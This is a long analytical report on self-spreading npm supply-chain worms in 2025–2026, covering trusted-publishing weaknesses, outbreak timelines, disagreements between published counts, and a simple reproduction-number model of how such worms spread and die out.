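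Two later cases followed the same pattern. On 28 August, someone published ten malicious versions of OpenAPI React Query Codegen, a tool that generates code for web applications, and all ten had valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026). The second case, in September, involved GHAPPIER, a loader that fetches further malware and then gives the attacker remote control of the machine.

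*Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports the security firm CloudSEK's findings about an attack on dforge-mcp, a package that lets AI models use outside tools. On 9 September, the attacker used a maintainer's account for 105 minutes. They changed three lines so that any push to the main branch would start the release workflow, and 14 minutes later rewrote the workflow to publish without supervision. The first attempt broke the package's installation. The next contained the malware's loader and was the newest version for more than 35 minutes. The malware ran when a user started the program rather than during installation, so blocking install scripts would not have stopped it.

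CloudSEK found no flaw in GitHub, npm or the package. Permission to push code had become permission to publish, which the registry allows under the trusted publishing registration. CloudSEK advises setting an alert for any change to what triggers a release workflow. That alert would have given the maintainer of dforge-mcp 14 minutes' warning before the workflow could publish on its own, but it would have given no warning at keyv.

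### Reclaimed repository names

Researchers at Bloom Security found a way for an attacker to publish a package through trusted publishing without getting into the victim's account or workflow. When a maintainer registered a repository, npm recorded its address (the owner's name and the repository's name). GitHub also gives each repository a permanent number and includes it in identity tokens, but npm didn't check that number until the first successful release. If the maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository before then, someone else might be able to claim the old address and publish the package from it.

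Adebayo (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* that an attacker could have used this flaw to take over more than 1,500 packages, with 10 million downloads between them. The figure is not a count of actual takeovers. The exposed packages were ones where somebody had set up trusted publishing and then not used it. Most active users were not exposed, since a single successful release from the registered repository closed the hole.

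Bloom reported the problem on 6 June 2026, and GitHub changed the rules in October. A new registration now expires unless the project publishes through it within 48 hours, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026). The first release ties the registration to the repository's permanent number, and switching to another repository requires a new registration. GitHub also stopped accepting identity tokens from workflows triggered by issue comments, which almost anyone can post on a public project.

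The deadline is a nuisance for packages that rarely change. GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) announced in February that maintainers could register many packages at once. A maintainer who does that now must release a new version of each one within two days, or register any that miss the deadline again later.

### Why defenders still recommend it

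After TanStack, GitHub said that removing long-lived credentials from build systems is still the "number one thing" a project can do against these attacks. ChainDrop's later spread supports this more than its first hour does. Of the 444 infected packages Likhith counted, only Wray's 11 went out through trusted publishing. The worm infected the other 433 with credentials it had collected from victims. Endor Labs found that this later spread typically relied on stolen npm tokens and produced releases without provenance. Elastic Security Labs' description of stolen npm credentials therefore fits the later spread better than the original break-in.

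If those other maintainers had made their packages refuse tokens, the worm would have needed a way into each project's release workflow. A worm can automate part of that work, as IronWorm did, but this route is slower and leaves visible commits. Stored tokens let the worm spread through hundreds of smaller packages, but Wray's 11 packages accounted for the overwhelming majority of the downloads, and trusted publishing did not protect them.

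A stolen identity is also useful for much less time than a stolen token. At TanStack, each burst of releases came within seconds of the end of a workflow run, and the attacker needed another run to publish again. Most of the npm tokens that leaked in November 2025 still worked about a week later. But a hijacked GitHub account can start new releases until the owner gets it back. npm's answer to that, and to Linsley's complaint about the lack of review, is staged publishing, which holds a release until a maintainer approves it with a second factor.

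Many of the most popular packages still don't use trusted publishing. getcommit.dev surveyed top npm packages after a March 2026 attack on axios, a popular library for web requests. Its report, *Half of npm’s Top Packages Don’t Use Trusted Publishing*, found that trusted publishing was well established among build tools such as webpack, vite and rollup, which already automated their releases. TypeScript, ESLint, Prettier and Jest had not adopted it, and neither had small utilities such as minimatch. Minimatch has 613 million downloads a week, and only one account can publish it. Few developers install it on purpose, but it arrives as an indirect dependency of other packages.

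Some projects also can't easily switch to trusted publishing. npm supports it only from GitHub Actions, GitLab and, since April 2026, CircleCI, and only on machines those services run. A company that builds its packages on its own servers still needs a token or a person to publish them.

Even these adoption figures may overstate the protection, because a package can use trusted publishing and still accept tokens. axios may have done so in March, when someone published malicious versions with a stolen token. According to the survey, axios adopted trusted publishing after that attack. But Likhith says the malicious versions stood out because they lacked the usual trusted-publishing data, which would mean that axios was already using trusted publishing and still accepted tokens.

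## How fast and how widely the npm worms spread before containment

On 4 August 2026, the ChainDrop attack infected 444 npm packages in under four hours, and about 97 percent of those infections came after the first public warning. Likhith's timeline of that day is unusually detailed, so ChainDrop is the best case for studying how an npm worm spreads over time. Records of the other outbreaks are less complete, and published figures for a single outbreak can differ by a factor of three.

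### ChainDrop by the clock

The poisoned release of keyv went public at 09:35 UTC. At 09:38 the worm published a copy of itself in @thiennq/docs-viewer, a documentation viewer unconnected with keyv. Three minutes is very little time for a build to install keyv and for the worm to steal a publishing credential from it, but it is possible because developers and build systems download keyv about 154 million times a week, or roughly 15,000 times a minute. Alternatively, the attackers may already have held the docs-viewer maintainer's credential.

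Automated monitoring detected the attack almost immediately. StepSecurity's feed of suspicious releases flagged new versions from 09:40. Elastic Security Labs got an automatic alert at 5:39 a.m. "EST", which is 09:39 UTC if the company meant the daylight time then in force in New York. The first public warning came at 10:17, when someone filed an urgent issue on cacheable, another of Wray's projects, and called the attack a worm. By then it had reached only 12 packages, ten of them Wray's.

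Many npm packages belong to a namespace, a shared prefix that marks them as one person's or company's. At 10:19, two minutes after the alarm, the worm published poisoned versions of 42 packages under @ornikar. At 10:39 it added 152 more under @onereach and @or-sdk. npm started removing poisoned versions that same minute, beginning with one that had been public for 28 minutes, and restored keyv to version 5.6.0 at about 11:15. The worm kept spreading, and by 13:20 it had infected 433 packages besides Wray's 11, including 141 under @servicetitan.

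Cleanup took much longer than infection. At 18:10 all of Wray's packages were back to safe versions, but npm still listed poisoned versions of one Picsart package and one Deliveroo package as the newest. Both versions had been public for more than seven and a half hours.

npm evidently didn't halt all publishing, its plan since 2016 for stopping a worm, because ChainDrop was still publishing three hours after the alarm. A halt at 10:18 would have spared almost all of the 444 packages. It would also have blocked every legitimate release on the registry, on the strength of some automated alerts and one bug report.

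### An average doubling time of 26 minutes

A worm's speed can be expressed as the time it takes to double. ChainDrop spread from one package at 09:35 to 444 at 13:20, 225 minutes later. That growth takes log₂(444), or about 8.8, doublings, so the average doubling time was about 26 minutes.

That average fits almost none of the outbreak. The table compares Likhith's timeline with a smooth curve that doubles every 26 minutes. The comparison assumes that the worm infected each namespace at the single time Likhith gives for it, and that packages without a listed time were infected after 10:39, as the order of the timeline suggests.

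| Time (UTC) | Event | Infected packages | Smooth curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:35 | Attacker releases keyv 6.0.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 09:38 | Worm publishes its first copy | 2 | 1 |
| 10:17 | First public alarm | 12 | 3 |
| 10:37 | Worm reaches Picsart | 64 | 5 |
| 10:39 | Worm reaches @onereach and @or-sdk; npm starts removals | 216 | 6 |
| 13:20 | End of the counting period | 444 | 444 |

Between the alarm and the first removal, the number of infected packages doubled about every five minutes. The next doubling took more than two and a half hours. By about 18:05 defenders were removing the last few infected packages, whereas extrapolating from the 26-minute figure would have given a million.

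The jumps come from a few large collections of packages. Six namespaces supplied 385 of the 433 packages that the worm infected by itself: @servicetitan (141), @onereach (78), @or-sdk (74), @ornikar (42), @qlik (28) and @nebula.js (22). These probably belong to fewer than six organizations, since the names and timing suggest that @or-sdk belongs to OneReach, and nebula.js is a charting library from Qlik. To infect all 141 ServiceTitan packages, the worm needed only one credential with permission to publish them.

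The growth rate is lower when measured by publisher. If Wray counts as one publisher and each of the 14 other namespaces as another, ChainDrop went from 1 publisher to 15 in 225 minutes, doubling on average in just under an hour. This is closer to the rate at which the worm reached new victims. But with so few victims, one installation at a large company can change the rate a lot, so it would be a poor basis for predicting the next outbreak.

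### Large collections in March and May

The same thing had happened on a smaller scale on 20 March 2026, when CanisterWorm appeared less than a day after an attack on the security scanner Trivy. This earlier worm also used a blockchain program to receive instructions. That evening, Eriksen (2026), in *TeamPCP deploys CanisterWorm on NPM following Trivy compromise*, listed 47 infected packages, with 28 under @EmilGroup, 16 under @opengov and three from other publishers.

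The TanStack wave of 11 May had two different phases. In the first, a single release workflow published 84 releases of TanStack's own 42 packages within six minutes. That speed shows how quickly npm accepts releases, but it is weak evidence of how quickly a worm finds new victims.

In the second phase, the worm spread on its own. By the end of the day, Unit 42 (2026) had recorded 373 malicious versions of 169 npm packages, along with some on PyPI. Of the npm packages, 127 were outside TanStack, and two publishers accounted for 60 percent of those. The automation company UiPath had 57, and @squawk, a set of aviation data packages, had 19.

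#### Whether 637 counts packages or versions

On 19 May an attacker got into atool, an npm account that could publish 547 packages, many of them from the AntV family of charting libraries. The text of Pico (2026) reports 637 compromised versions across 323 packages, and every other careful count agrees that 637 is the number of versions. The often-repeated figure of 637 packages comes from the article's title, *637 npm Packages Compromised in 39 Minutes*.

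According to SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* (2026), there were about twice as many versions as packages because the attacker published in two bursts, from 01:39 to 01:56 UTC and from 02:05 to 02:06, and nearly every package got a new version in each. The attacker published about 314 versions in the second burst, within a minute or two. SafeDep reports that publishing ended by 02:06, which would make the attack 27 minutes long instead of 39.

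The smaller differences between the counts come mostly from method. OpenSourceMalware (2026) first searched npm's index and got too low a number, then downloaded the full release history of all 547 packages and found 639 new versions of 318 packages. It also found a second hijacked account, with six more malicious packages. OSV's *Malicious code in @antv/mcp-server-antv (npm)* (2026), a record in a public database of malicious packages, lists 631 versions of 314 packages. Unit 42 counts 639 versions of 323 packages, which would match SafeDep's headline figure of 317 packages plus the six from the second account.

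The speed shows that a program did the publishing. Pico concludes that the program was a worm, but a simple script with one stolen token could have published just as fast. The malware in the packages could spread to other maintainers, but almost everything in these counts came from a single account. The wave therefore involved hardly any spread between maintainers, although Unit 42 says it had the most packages in one hour of any Shai-Hulud wave up to then.

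### Why counts of one outbreak differ

There are at least four published estimates of ChainDrop's size. Likhith reported 444 packages and 2,212 versions, based on StepSecurity's monitoring between 09:40 and 13:20, and warned at 18:10 that the numbers were still rising. Another pair of figures, 452 packages and 2,251 versions, is about 2 percent higher on both measures, which is consistent with a slightly later count of the same kind.

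Endor Labs' *npm malware compromises keyv and cacheable with 500m weekly downloads* (2026) reports 384 compromised packages and 1,136 compromised versions. Endor Labs counted only releases it had verified as carrying the same main payload, and described the total as a minimum. Microsoft reported "more than 400 packages."

TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* credits its figure to Aikido, but no other count of packages is close to it. The figure is almost certainly a count of versions from partway through the day, mislabeled as packages, because it falls between Endor Labs' count of versions and Likhith's.

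The number of poisoned versions is a particularly poor guide to how many projects ChainDrop got into. The worm made about five poisoned versions of each package it infected, while the AntV attacker made two. Likhith explains that the worm republished dozens of old versions of many packages along with the newest. Someone checking a lockfile still needs the complete list of poisoned versions.

Package counts for the November 2025 outbreak, Shai-Hulud 2.0, also vary. NCSC New Zealand's *New wave of widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025), a government alert from the day after the outbreak, gives almost 500. BeyondMachines (2025) gives 492 to 1,000, "depending on sources of reporting," and more than 350 hijacked maintainer accounts. The upper figure is hard to believe because SecurityWeek's *New ‘Sandworm_Mode’ Supply Chain Attack Hits NPM* puts the Shai-Hulud total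 for September and November together at roughly 800 packages. If November accounts for 500 of those, September had about 300, well above the 180 or so in the first news reports.

#### Download figures

The largest numbers in the headlines are download counts. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) gives a total of two billion a month, Elastic Security Labs gives 1.3 billion a month, and Endor Labs gives 515 million a week for Wray's packages alone, or about 2.2 billion a month. Elastic's list of popular packages leaves out file-entry-cache, which has about 640 million downloads a month. Adding it brings Elastic's total to about two billion, so the three figures are closer than they look.

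These figures count downloads of every version of each package over a whole week or month, so they don't show how many people downloaded the worm. They can also count the same installation several times. The three most downloaded packages, keyv, flat-cache and file-entry-cache, each have between 147 and 154 million downloads a week. Such similar numbers suggest that many installations include all three, an overlap that Endor Labs warns about.

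The poisoned version of keyv was the default for about 100 minutes. At the average rate, people and builds would have downloaded keyv 1.5 million times in that period, which is a rough ceiling on downloads of the poisoned version. Most of those downloads were probably of older versions. Lockfiles would have kept many projects on the version they already used, and projects that accepted any compatible 5.x release would not have picked up the poisoned one, because it was a new major version, 6.0.0. The poisoned versions of flat-cache and file-entry-cache were numbered as ordinary bug fixes, so they could reach projects that keyv 6.0.0 could not.

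Unit 42's estimate of 520 million TanStack downloads "in the affected window" needs the same caution. Keyv gets 154 million downloads in a week, so the TanStack figure can't be the number of poisoned installs that evening.

### Fifteen outbreaks, most of them small

Most npm worms have spread far less widely than ChainDrop. Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) reports that SANDWORM_MODE, in February 2026, consisted of 19 packages with names resembling those of popular ones. SecurityWeek adds that they came from two publisher names. The 19 are packages the attackers uploaded themselves, so the number doesn't measure how far the worm spread.

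Integrity360 describes an outbreak in at least 16 packages, including several from the company Namastex Labs. The malware looked for the same secrets as CanisterSprawl and spread in the same way, and the two are probably the same worm. Unit 42 describes two more small attacks in late April. One used a malicious release of the command-line program for Bitwarden, a password manager, and the other infected four packages that developers use with SAP's business software. Those four packages had about 570,000 downloads a week in total.

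The only available count for IronWorm is weak. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) advises companies to check that npm has removed all 36 poisoned versions, but doesn't give the number of packages. Phoenix Security points out that conventional scanners had nothing to look for at the time. They match software against a public catalogue of known flaws, which had no entry for IronWorm.

In September 2026, Aikido found a known Shai-Hulud payload in four new npm releases. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) describes this as a return after a 111-day break. Counting back 111 days from Monday of that week (7 September) gives 19 May, the date of the AntV attack. The break seems to refer only to that payload, since ChainDrop appeared in between. The outbreak was tiny, but it is discouraging that npm accepted malware that researchers had already documented.

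The most recent worm infected Tensorlake, a package for building applications on the cloud service of the same name. According to The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026), the first malicious commit appeared in the project's public repository at 01:20 UTC on 7 October, and the project's release workflow published a single malicious version a day later. Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) went online at 02:54 on 8 October. If the release also came on the 8th, Socket published its warning less than three hours later.

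A dash in the table means the named sources give no figure. Alarm and removal times start from the first poisoned release, except the removal times for PostHog and Postman, which start from each company's own infection.

| Outbreak | Date | Packages | Versions | Time to first alarm | Time to removal | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shai-Hulud | September 2025 | More than 180 in early reports, later perhaps 300 | – | – | – | Help Net Security; SecurityWeek |
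| Shai-Hulud 2.0 | 24 November 2025 | Almost 500 | – | About 3 hours | 5 hours at PostHog, 6 to 11 at Postman | NCSC New Zealand; ilert; Chehab |
| SANDWORM_MODE | February 2026 | 19 | – | – | – | Help Net Security |
| CanisterWorm | 20 March 2026 | 47 at first count | – | – | – | Eriksen |
| Namastex (probably CanisterSprawl) | April 2026 | At least 16 | – | – | – | Integrity360 |
| Bitwarden command-line program | 22 April 2026 | 1 | 1 | – | – | Unit 42 |
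| SAP | 29 April 2026 | 4 | 4 | – | – | Unit 42 |
| TanStack | 11 May 2026 | 169 | 373 | – | – | Unit 42 |
| AntV | 19 May 2026 | 314 to 323 | 631 to 639 | – | – | OSV; Unit 42 |
| Miasma (Red Hat) | 1 June 2026 | At least 32 | – | – | – | Unit 42 |
| IronWorm | Reported 3 June 2026 | – | 36 | – | – | Tech Jack Solutions |
| ChainDrop | 4 August 2026 | 444 | 2,212 | 5 minutes (automated), 43 minutes (public) | 64 minutes for the first, more than 8.5 hours for the last | Likhith |
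| OpenAPI React Query Codegen | 28 August 2026 | 1 | 10 | – | – | Socket |
| Reused Shai-Hulud payload | September 2026 | Up to 4 | 4 | – | – | Woollacott |
| Tensorlake | 8 October 2026 | 1 | 1 | Probably under 3 hours | Same day | The Hacker News; Socket |

CanisterWorm was bigger than its first count suggests. VPNCentral's *CanisterWorm hits npm with self-spreading package malware that steals publisher tokens* (2026) cites Socket's count of 135 malicious package files by the following day and JFrog's later discovery of poisoned versions that earlier reports had missed.

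The three-hour figure for Shai-Hulud 2.0 is also approximate. According to CryptoSlate's *Malicious worm compromises crypto domains in supply-chain attack*, Aikido's monitoring flagged the AsyncAPI packages at about 03:16 UTC on 24 November. Chehab puts the first infected AsyncAPI releases at around midnight. But BeyondMachines dates the start of the attack to 21 November, which would mean it went unnoticed for three days.

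Whichever start date is right, the security company Aikido had flagged the packages almost two hours before Postman's build ran at 05:00 UTC and installed them. The ChainDrop timeline also has a gap between an automated alert and anyone acting on it. Automated monitors had raised alerts by 09:40, but npm didn't make its first removal until 10:39, and in that hour the number of infected packages rose from 2 to 216.

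### The source code goes public

On the evening of 12 May 2026, the day after the TanStack attack, the complete source code of Mini Shai-Hulud appeared in public GitHub repositories. Unit 42 attributes the release to TeamPCP. The repositories were soon removed, but Unit 42 considers the toolkit publicly available from that point on. The toolkit included the programs that poison a build cache and extract a running job's identity token, and the component that steals credentials and spreads the worm.

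Before the code was published, a shared payload was decent evidence that two attacks had the same author. Unit 42 now warns against naming a culprit from the code alone. Miasma hit Red Hat's packages less than three weeks after the code's publication. Unit 42 traces Miasma to that code but can't tell whether TeamPCP or someone else used it.

ChainDrop's origins are harder to determine. Microsoft calls it a variant of Mini Shai-Hulud, whereas Likhith calls it a heavily evolved descendant of Shai-Hulud 2.0. Unit 42 found that ChainDrop's operators registered their first three web addresses on 22 May, ten days after the code came out, and then waited more than ten weeks to attack. The timing would fit someone who had downloaded the code and was adapting it, but it would also fit an experienced group preparing its next campaign.

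New outbreaks were about as frequent after a working worm's code was published on 12 May as before. The table lists eight in the eight months before that date and seven in the almost seven months since, and the pace had already picked up in April. Most of the later outbreaks were small, and only two, AntV and ChainDrop, infected more than a few dozen packages. This is weak evidence about the effect of publication, because the list surely misses some attacks and there might have been fewer worms if the code had not been published.

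### Infected machines and stolen credentials

Anyone can check package counts against the public registry, but nobody has a comparable record of the machines that ran the worms. Unit 42 saw ChainDrop run in 10 separate environments, but that figure covers only what one security company detected, and one environment can contain many machines. A single company may see little of a worm's spread. When Trend Micro wrote about the September 2025 worm, it had not detected the worm on any customer's system, although the worm had already spread through scores of packages.

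Counting the repositories where the worms dumped stolen data doesn't give the number of victims either. Unit 42 found 453 of them for ChainDrop, all under five GitHub accounts. The best evidence comes from the November outbreak. The system descriptions that Wiz recovered suggest roughly 12,000 separate runs, but a single project that rebuilds every hour could have produced dozens of those.

Some machines kept running ChainDrop after npm had removed most of the packages, because removing a package prevents new downloads but doesn't stop copies that are already running. At 15:15 UTC on 4 August, the attackers registered a new web address for receiving stolen data and switched the worm to it. Over roughly the next 19 hours, Unit 42 saw traffic between that address and victims on four continents.

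Companies can also reinfect themselves. IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026) reports that incident responders at the security firm Sygnia have handled cases where the victim used its own poisoned packages internally. When the company restored a clean system, it installed the poisoned package and the infection could start over. For such a company, containment can take longer than the removal times in the table.

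It is even less clear how many stolen credentials attackers have used later. They used PostHog's within hours, but may have held the nx tokens for weeks before using them. Tech Jack Solutions recommends that IronWorm's victims check their packages for unauthorized releases every week for 60 days, because it assumes attackers stockpile stolen credentials.

A release made with an old stolen token looks the same as one made with a newly stolen token, so the registry's records don't help much to show when a token was stolen. The atool account may have been compromised with an old token. Pico wrote that nobody yet knew how the attacker had got into it, and a token from any of the earlier leaks would have been enough to publish all 637 versions.

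## What decides whether a registry worm keeps growing

ChainDrop infected 444 packages, a tiny part of npm, which held nearly four million packages in September 2023 (Robinson, Ikram and colleagues, 2026, *Original Sin of npm*). In 2016, CERT/CC warned that a worm could compromise most of the npm ecosystem. No worm has come close to that, and a simple model helps explain why.

### New publishers per infected publisher

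The model counts publishers instead of packages, because a worm needs a new publishing credential for each hop, however many packages that credential covers. A publisher here is any person, company or automated account that can release packages. Suppose a worm has just released poisoned versions of one publisher's packages. On average, those versions lead to R newly infected publishers, where

R = T × q × s × L

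- T is the number of hours the poisoned versions stay available.
- L is the number of fresh installs of those versions per hour.
- q is the share of those installs that run the worm.
- s is the share of the machines running it that hold a usable publishing credential the worm hasn't already stolen.

T times L is the number of fresh installs before someone removes the poisoned versions. Multiplying that by q gives the number of machines that run the worm, and then multiplying by s gives the number of new publishers.

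If R is 2, one infected publisher leads to two more, then four, then eight. If R is 0.5, each round of infections is half the size of the last and the outbreak dies out. The expected total, counting the first publisher, is 1 + R + R² + …, which equals 1/(1 − R) when R is below 1. An R of 0.5 therefore gives two infected publishers on average, and an R of 0.9 gives ten. Defenders can stop a worm without preventing every infection, as long as they keep R below 1.

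The following example uses invented numbers. A publisher's poisoned versions get 200 fresh installs an hour, and half of those installs run its code, so the worm starts on 100 machines an hour. The table shows R for different values of T and s.

| Hours available (T) | s = 0.1% | s = 0.5% | s = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 6 | 12 |

If s is 0.5 percent, the worm gains a new publisher every two hours, so it keeps growing unless defenders usually remove poisoned versions within two hours. If s is 0.1 percent, they have ten hours. Halving any of the four factors halves R. Defenders can do this by removing versions sooner, delaying installs with a cooldown, blocking install scripts or getting rid of stored tokens.

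R doesn't measure speed. The outbreak with an R of 1.2 grows, but each hop takes six hours on average if installs arrive steadily over the 12 hours. An R above 1 also doesn't guarantee an outbreak. If R is 1.5 and the number of new victims varies purely by chance (a Poisson distribution), a worm starting from one publisher has about a 42 percent chance of dying out on its own.

### Rough values for T, q and s

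The best data on T comes from *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), which reconstructs 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks on npm and PyPI that used stolen credentials. The releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and 36 were gone within a day. The longest known case lasted two and a half days.

The sample covers well-documented attacks and includes only one or two packages from each large campaign, so it probably misses obscure packages that stayed up longer. Semgrep's *Why Do Worms Work* (2026) notes that the packages a worm reaches later are usually smaller and less closely watched. They also get fewer installs, so a longer T tends to come with a smaller L.

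R would be much higher if removal were slow. A 2020 study found that malicious packages stayed available for 209 days on average. At that T, R is about 500 even in the 0.1 percent column of the example.

The factor q was probably high until npm stopped running install scripts by default. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) reports that only 2.2 percent of packages declare such scripts, so blocking them lowers q without affecting most packages. The September 2025 worm also lowered q by skipping Windows, and ChainDrop lowers it by stopping if the machine's language is set to Russian.

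The factor s is the hardest to estimate. Wiz's *Snipping the Long Tail of Shai-Hulud 2.0* counts more than 12,000 separate machines infected in the November 2025 outbreak. By 28 December, roughly a dozen of the leaked npm tokens still worked, less than 10 percent of the total. That suggests the worm stole at least about 120 working tokens, or one for every 100 machines.

That figure is rough. The true number of tokens could be several times higher, since "more than 90 percent" might mean 98 percent, but some of the tokens may not have had permission to publish anything. The value has probably fallen since then, as more projects have adopted trusted publishing and npm has shortened the life of tokens. It also falls during an outbreak, because maintainers who use the same tools share build systems and credentials, and stealing the same token twice doesn't help the worm spread.

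### Why downloads overstate installs

Download counts are a poor measure of L because they include every version of a package, and lockfiles keep many builds on older ones. He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025) found in *Pinning Is Futile* that 44 percent of the GitHub projects they studied had a lockfile stored with the code. Company mirrors and security scanners also add downloads without running the package.

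A machine with an older version of a package in its cache may not fetch the new, poisoned one, but a cached copy of the poisoned version can keep infecting machines after npm has removed the original.

Repeat installs also inflate the count. A project may build dozens of times a day and download its packages each time, but only the first infected build can give the worm a new credential. In a sample of 20,649 repositories of stolen data from the November 2025 outbreak, GitGuardian found each working secret in about eight places on average, although that was partly because the worm reused earlier victims' GitHub tokens.

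L also changes with the time of day. In September 2025, Eriksen told Krebs on Security that the worm might pick up again as the American east coast started work. GitGuardian reported that the November outbreak peaked in the morning and faded the same day. A worm released at a busy hour may therefore have an R above 1 when the same worm released at night would not, and an R calculated from a weekly average of L would not show this difference.

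#### The Backstage test runs

Likhith reports that ChainDrop reached few builds. His company, StepSecurity, monitors public projects' builds on GitHub. It searched roughly 44,000 runs from an eight-hour period and found 15 that had connected to the worm's server. Five were the company's own experiments, and the other ten belonged to Backstage, an open-source toolkit for building internal websites for developers.

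That is about one run in 4,400. The search would have missed any run where the worm failed before contacting the server, and it covered a much longer period than the one in which the poisoned keyv was available. Even so, the share is far smaller than one would expect from the download figures.

One of Backstage's tests creates a new application, as a new user would, and installs the newest available versions of everything it needs because the application has no lockfile. Between 09:31 and 10:40 UTC, every run of this test picked up a poisoned package, most likely keyv as an indirect dependency, even though nobody had changed Backstage's own lockfile. The runs came from unrelated branches, including automated updates and release preparations.

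Likhith points out that the same thing can happen in any job that checks whether a template or getting-started instructions still work. Such a test is meant to find out what a new user will get today, so a lockfile would defeat its purpose.

As far as Likhith could tell, the worm gained nothing from these ten runs. The affected workflows used no stored secrets, and their only credential was a GitHub token that expired when each job ended. In the model's terms, s was zero even though every install ran the worm.

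### How far a few maintainers can reach

The dependency network affects L because it determines who installs a package without asking for it. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) maps npm's network using data up to April 2018, when the registry had about 677,000 packages and 199,000 maintainers. It defines a package's reach as the number of other packages that depend on it, directly or indirectly. A maintainer's reach is the combined reach of all the packages they can publish.

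An average package reached about 230 others, while each of the top five reached more than 134,000. The number of maintainers who could each reach more than 10,000 packages rose from 59 in 2015 to 391. Twenty maintainers could together reach more than half of the registry, and adding more people to that group made little difference. Installing an average package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers.

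These numbers measure how far malicious code could travel, but a worm can infect a package within reach only if someone who can publish that package installs the poisoned version on a machine that holds a credential. Zimmermann and colleagues' main measure also leaves out development dependencies, the testing and building tools that a package's own developers install but its users don't. These tools may matter most to a worm's spread, because the people and builds that use them are the ones likely to hold publishing credentials. With development dependencies included, eslint-scope, which attackers hijacked in 2018, had a reach of more than 100,000 packages in the study, and 347 other packages had an even higher reach. ChainDrop's early victims included flat-cache and file-entry-cache, which ESLint uses.

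Newer studies find the same concentration. Robinson and colleagues examined about 1.08 million npm packages and found that 61 percent depended on at least one other. Nearly 22 percent had a known vulnerability somewhere among their dependencies, and just 23 vulnerabilities accounted for half of the cases. These vulnerabilities are accidental flaws that can persist in old versions for years, whereas a worm relies on people installing new versions. But both spread through the same few heavily used packages.

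He et al. studied which dependencies would accept a malicious update. They found that fixing the exact versions of direct dependencies may help little, because the indirect ones can still change. In projects with at least 498 dependencies, about a quarter of the GitHub projects studied, it slightly increased the risk of receiving a malicious update. npm normally tries to install one version of a package that meets every requirement for it. If exact version requirements conflict, npm installs several versions, each of which can bring in more packages that accept updates. A complete lockfile avoids this, but it protects only the project that owns it, because npm ignores the lockfiles of the packages a project installs.

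### Testing the model

The closest published simulation of a registry worm is also by He and colleagues, though it covers a single malicious update that doesn't copy itself. They used a September 2023 map of 1.57 million packages and 7.9 million dependencies. Each simulated attack compromised one of the 1,000 most influential packages, and the update spread to every package that would accept it. The average attack affected 1.93 percent of all npm downloads. That average fell by 30 percent if 100 carefully chosen packages pinned their dependencies to reviewed versions, and by 76 percent if npm also let those packages impose their full set of dependency versions on their users.

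npm had about 12 billion downloads a day in 2024, so 1.93 percent is almost 10 million an hour. Putting that into the model as L, with T at 3.1 hours, q at 1 and s at 1 percent, gives an R of about 300,000. That is more than the total number of npm maintainers in 2018, so these downloads can't be fresh installs in the sense that the model needs.

The result is similar for ChainDrop. The poisoned version of keyv was downloaded at most 1.5 million times while it was the default. With q at 1 and s at 1 percent, that many downloads would have produced 15,000 new publishers. The worm reached 14 namespaces besides Wray's packages, about a thousandth of that number. Lower values of q and s might explain some of that gap, but L is probably the main reason.

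The total number of victims can't show what R was at the start. ChainDrop's 15 publishers, counting Wray, passed on 14 infections in total, an average of 0.93 each. That average is just below 1 for every finished outbreak that started with one publisher, large or small, because every victim except the first has one source.

The worm spread from 1 publisher to 15 in 225 minutes, which is consistent with each infected publisher infecting 0.72 others an hour. At that rate, R (the average number of others each infected publisher infects) would be below 1 only if defenders removed poisoned versions within about 83 minutes. Some versions stayed up for more than seven and a half hours, long enough for an R above 5. Another five hours of growth at the same rate would have produced more than 500 infected publishers, but the actual number was far lower.

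The most likely explanation is that some publishers spread the worm much more than others. At least eight of the 14 namespaces had been infected by 10:39, while the poisoned keyv was still the default version. Wray's packages may have infected most of the others directly. Those victims' packages had far fewer users and may have infected almost nobody. In that case, R was perhaps 10 or more for Wray and close to zero for everyone else. The public record doesn't show which package infected each victim, so this is a guess, but it would explain why the worm slowed down before npm had finished the cleanup.

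The November outbreak was also uneven. Wiz found that two packages, one from Postman and one from AsyncAPI, caused more than 60 percent of infections. An average R is therefore a poor guide to the next outbreak. If most publishers infect nobody and a few infect dozens, most worms will die out, but a rare one will reach a publisher like Wray and spread suddenly. Eriksen warned of such a "super-spreader attack" in September 2025.

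Semgrep wrote in May 2026 that spread beyond the first victim had become "a lot more limited" in recent attacks. Less than three months later, ChainDrop's own spread accounted for nearly all of the packages it affected. That contradicts Semgrep's description if one counts packages, but the description is still fairly accurate for the number of publishers.

### Worms that search for their hosts

Earlier internet worms fit a similar model. Code Red in 2001 and Slammer in 2003 spread by trying internet addresses at random and infecting any machine with a particular flaw. For such a worm, R is the number of addresses an infected machine tries per hour, times the share of addresses with a vulnerable machine, times the number of hours before someone cleans or disconnects the infected machine. The mathematics comes from the study of disease. *E-UDE* (2026), a paper on modelling malware, cites Kermack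 and McKendrick's 1927 theory of epidemics and a 2002 model of Code Red.

The main difference between a registry worm and a scanning worm is that a registry worm has to wait for someone to install it. A scanning worm contacts machines itself, so it can spread faster by trying more addresses. Slammer found most of the vulnerable machines on the internet in about ten minutes. A registry worm can't make a build run sooner, but it can improve its chances of being installed by poisoning more packages. Republishing old versions, as ChainDrop did, may also help by catching projects that don't accept the newest major release.

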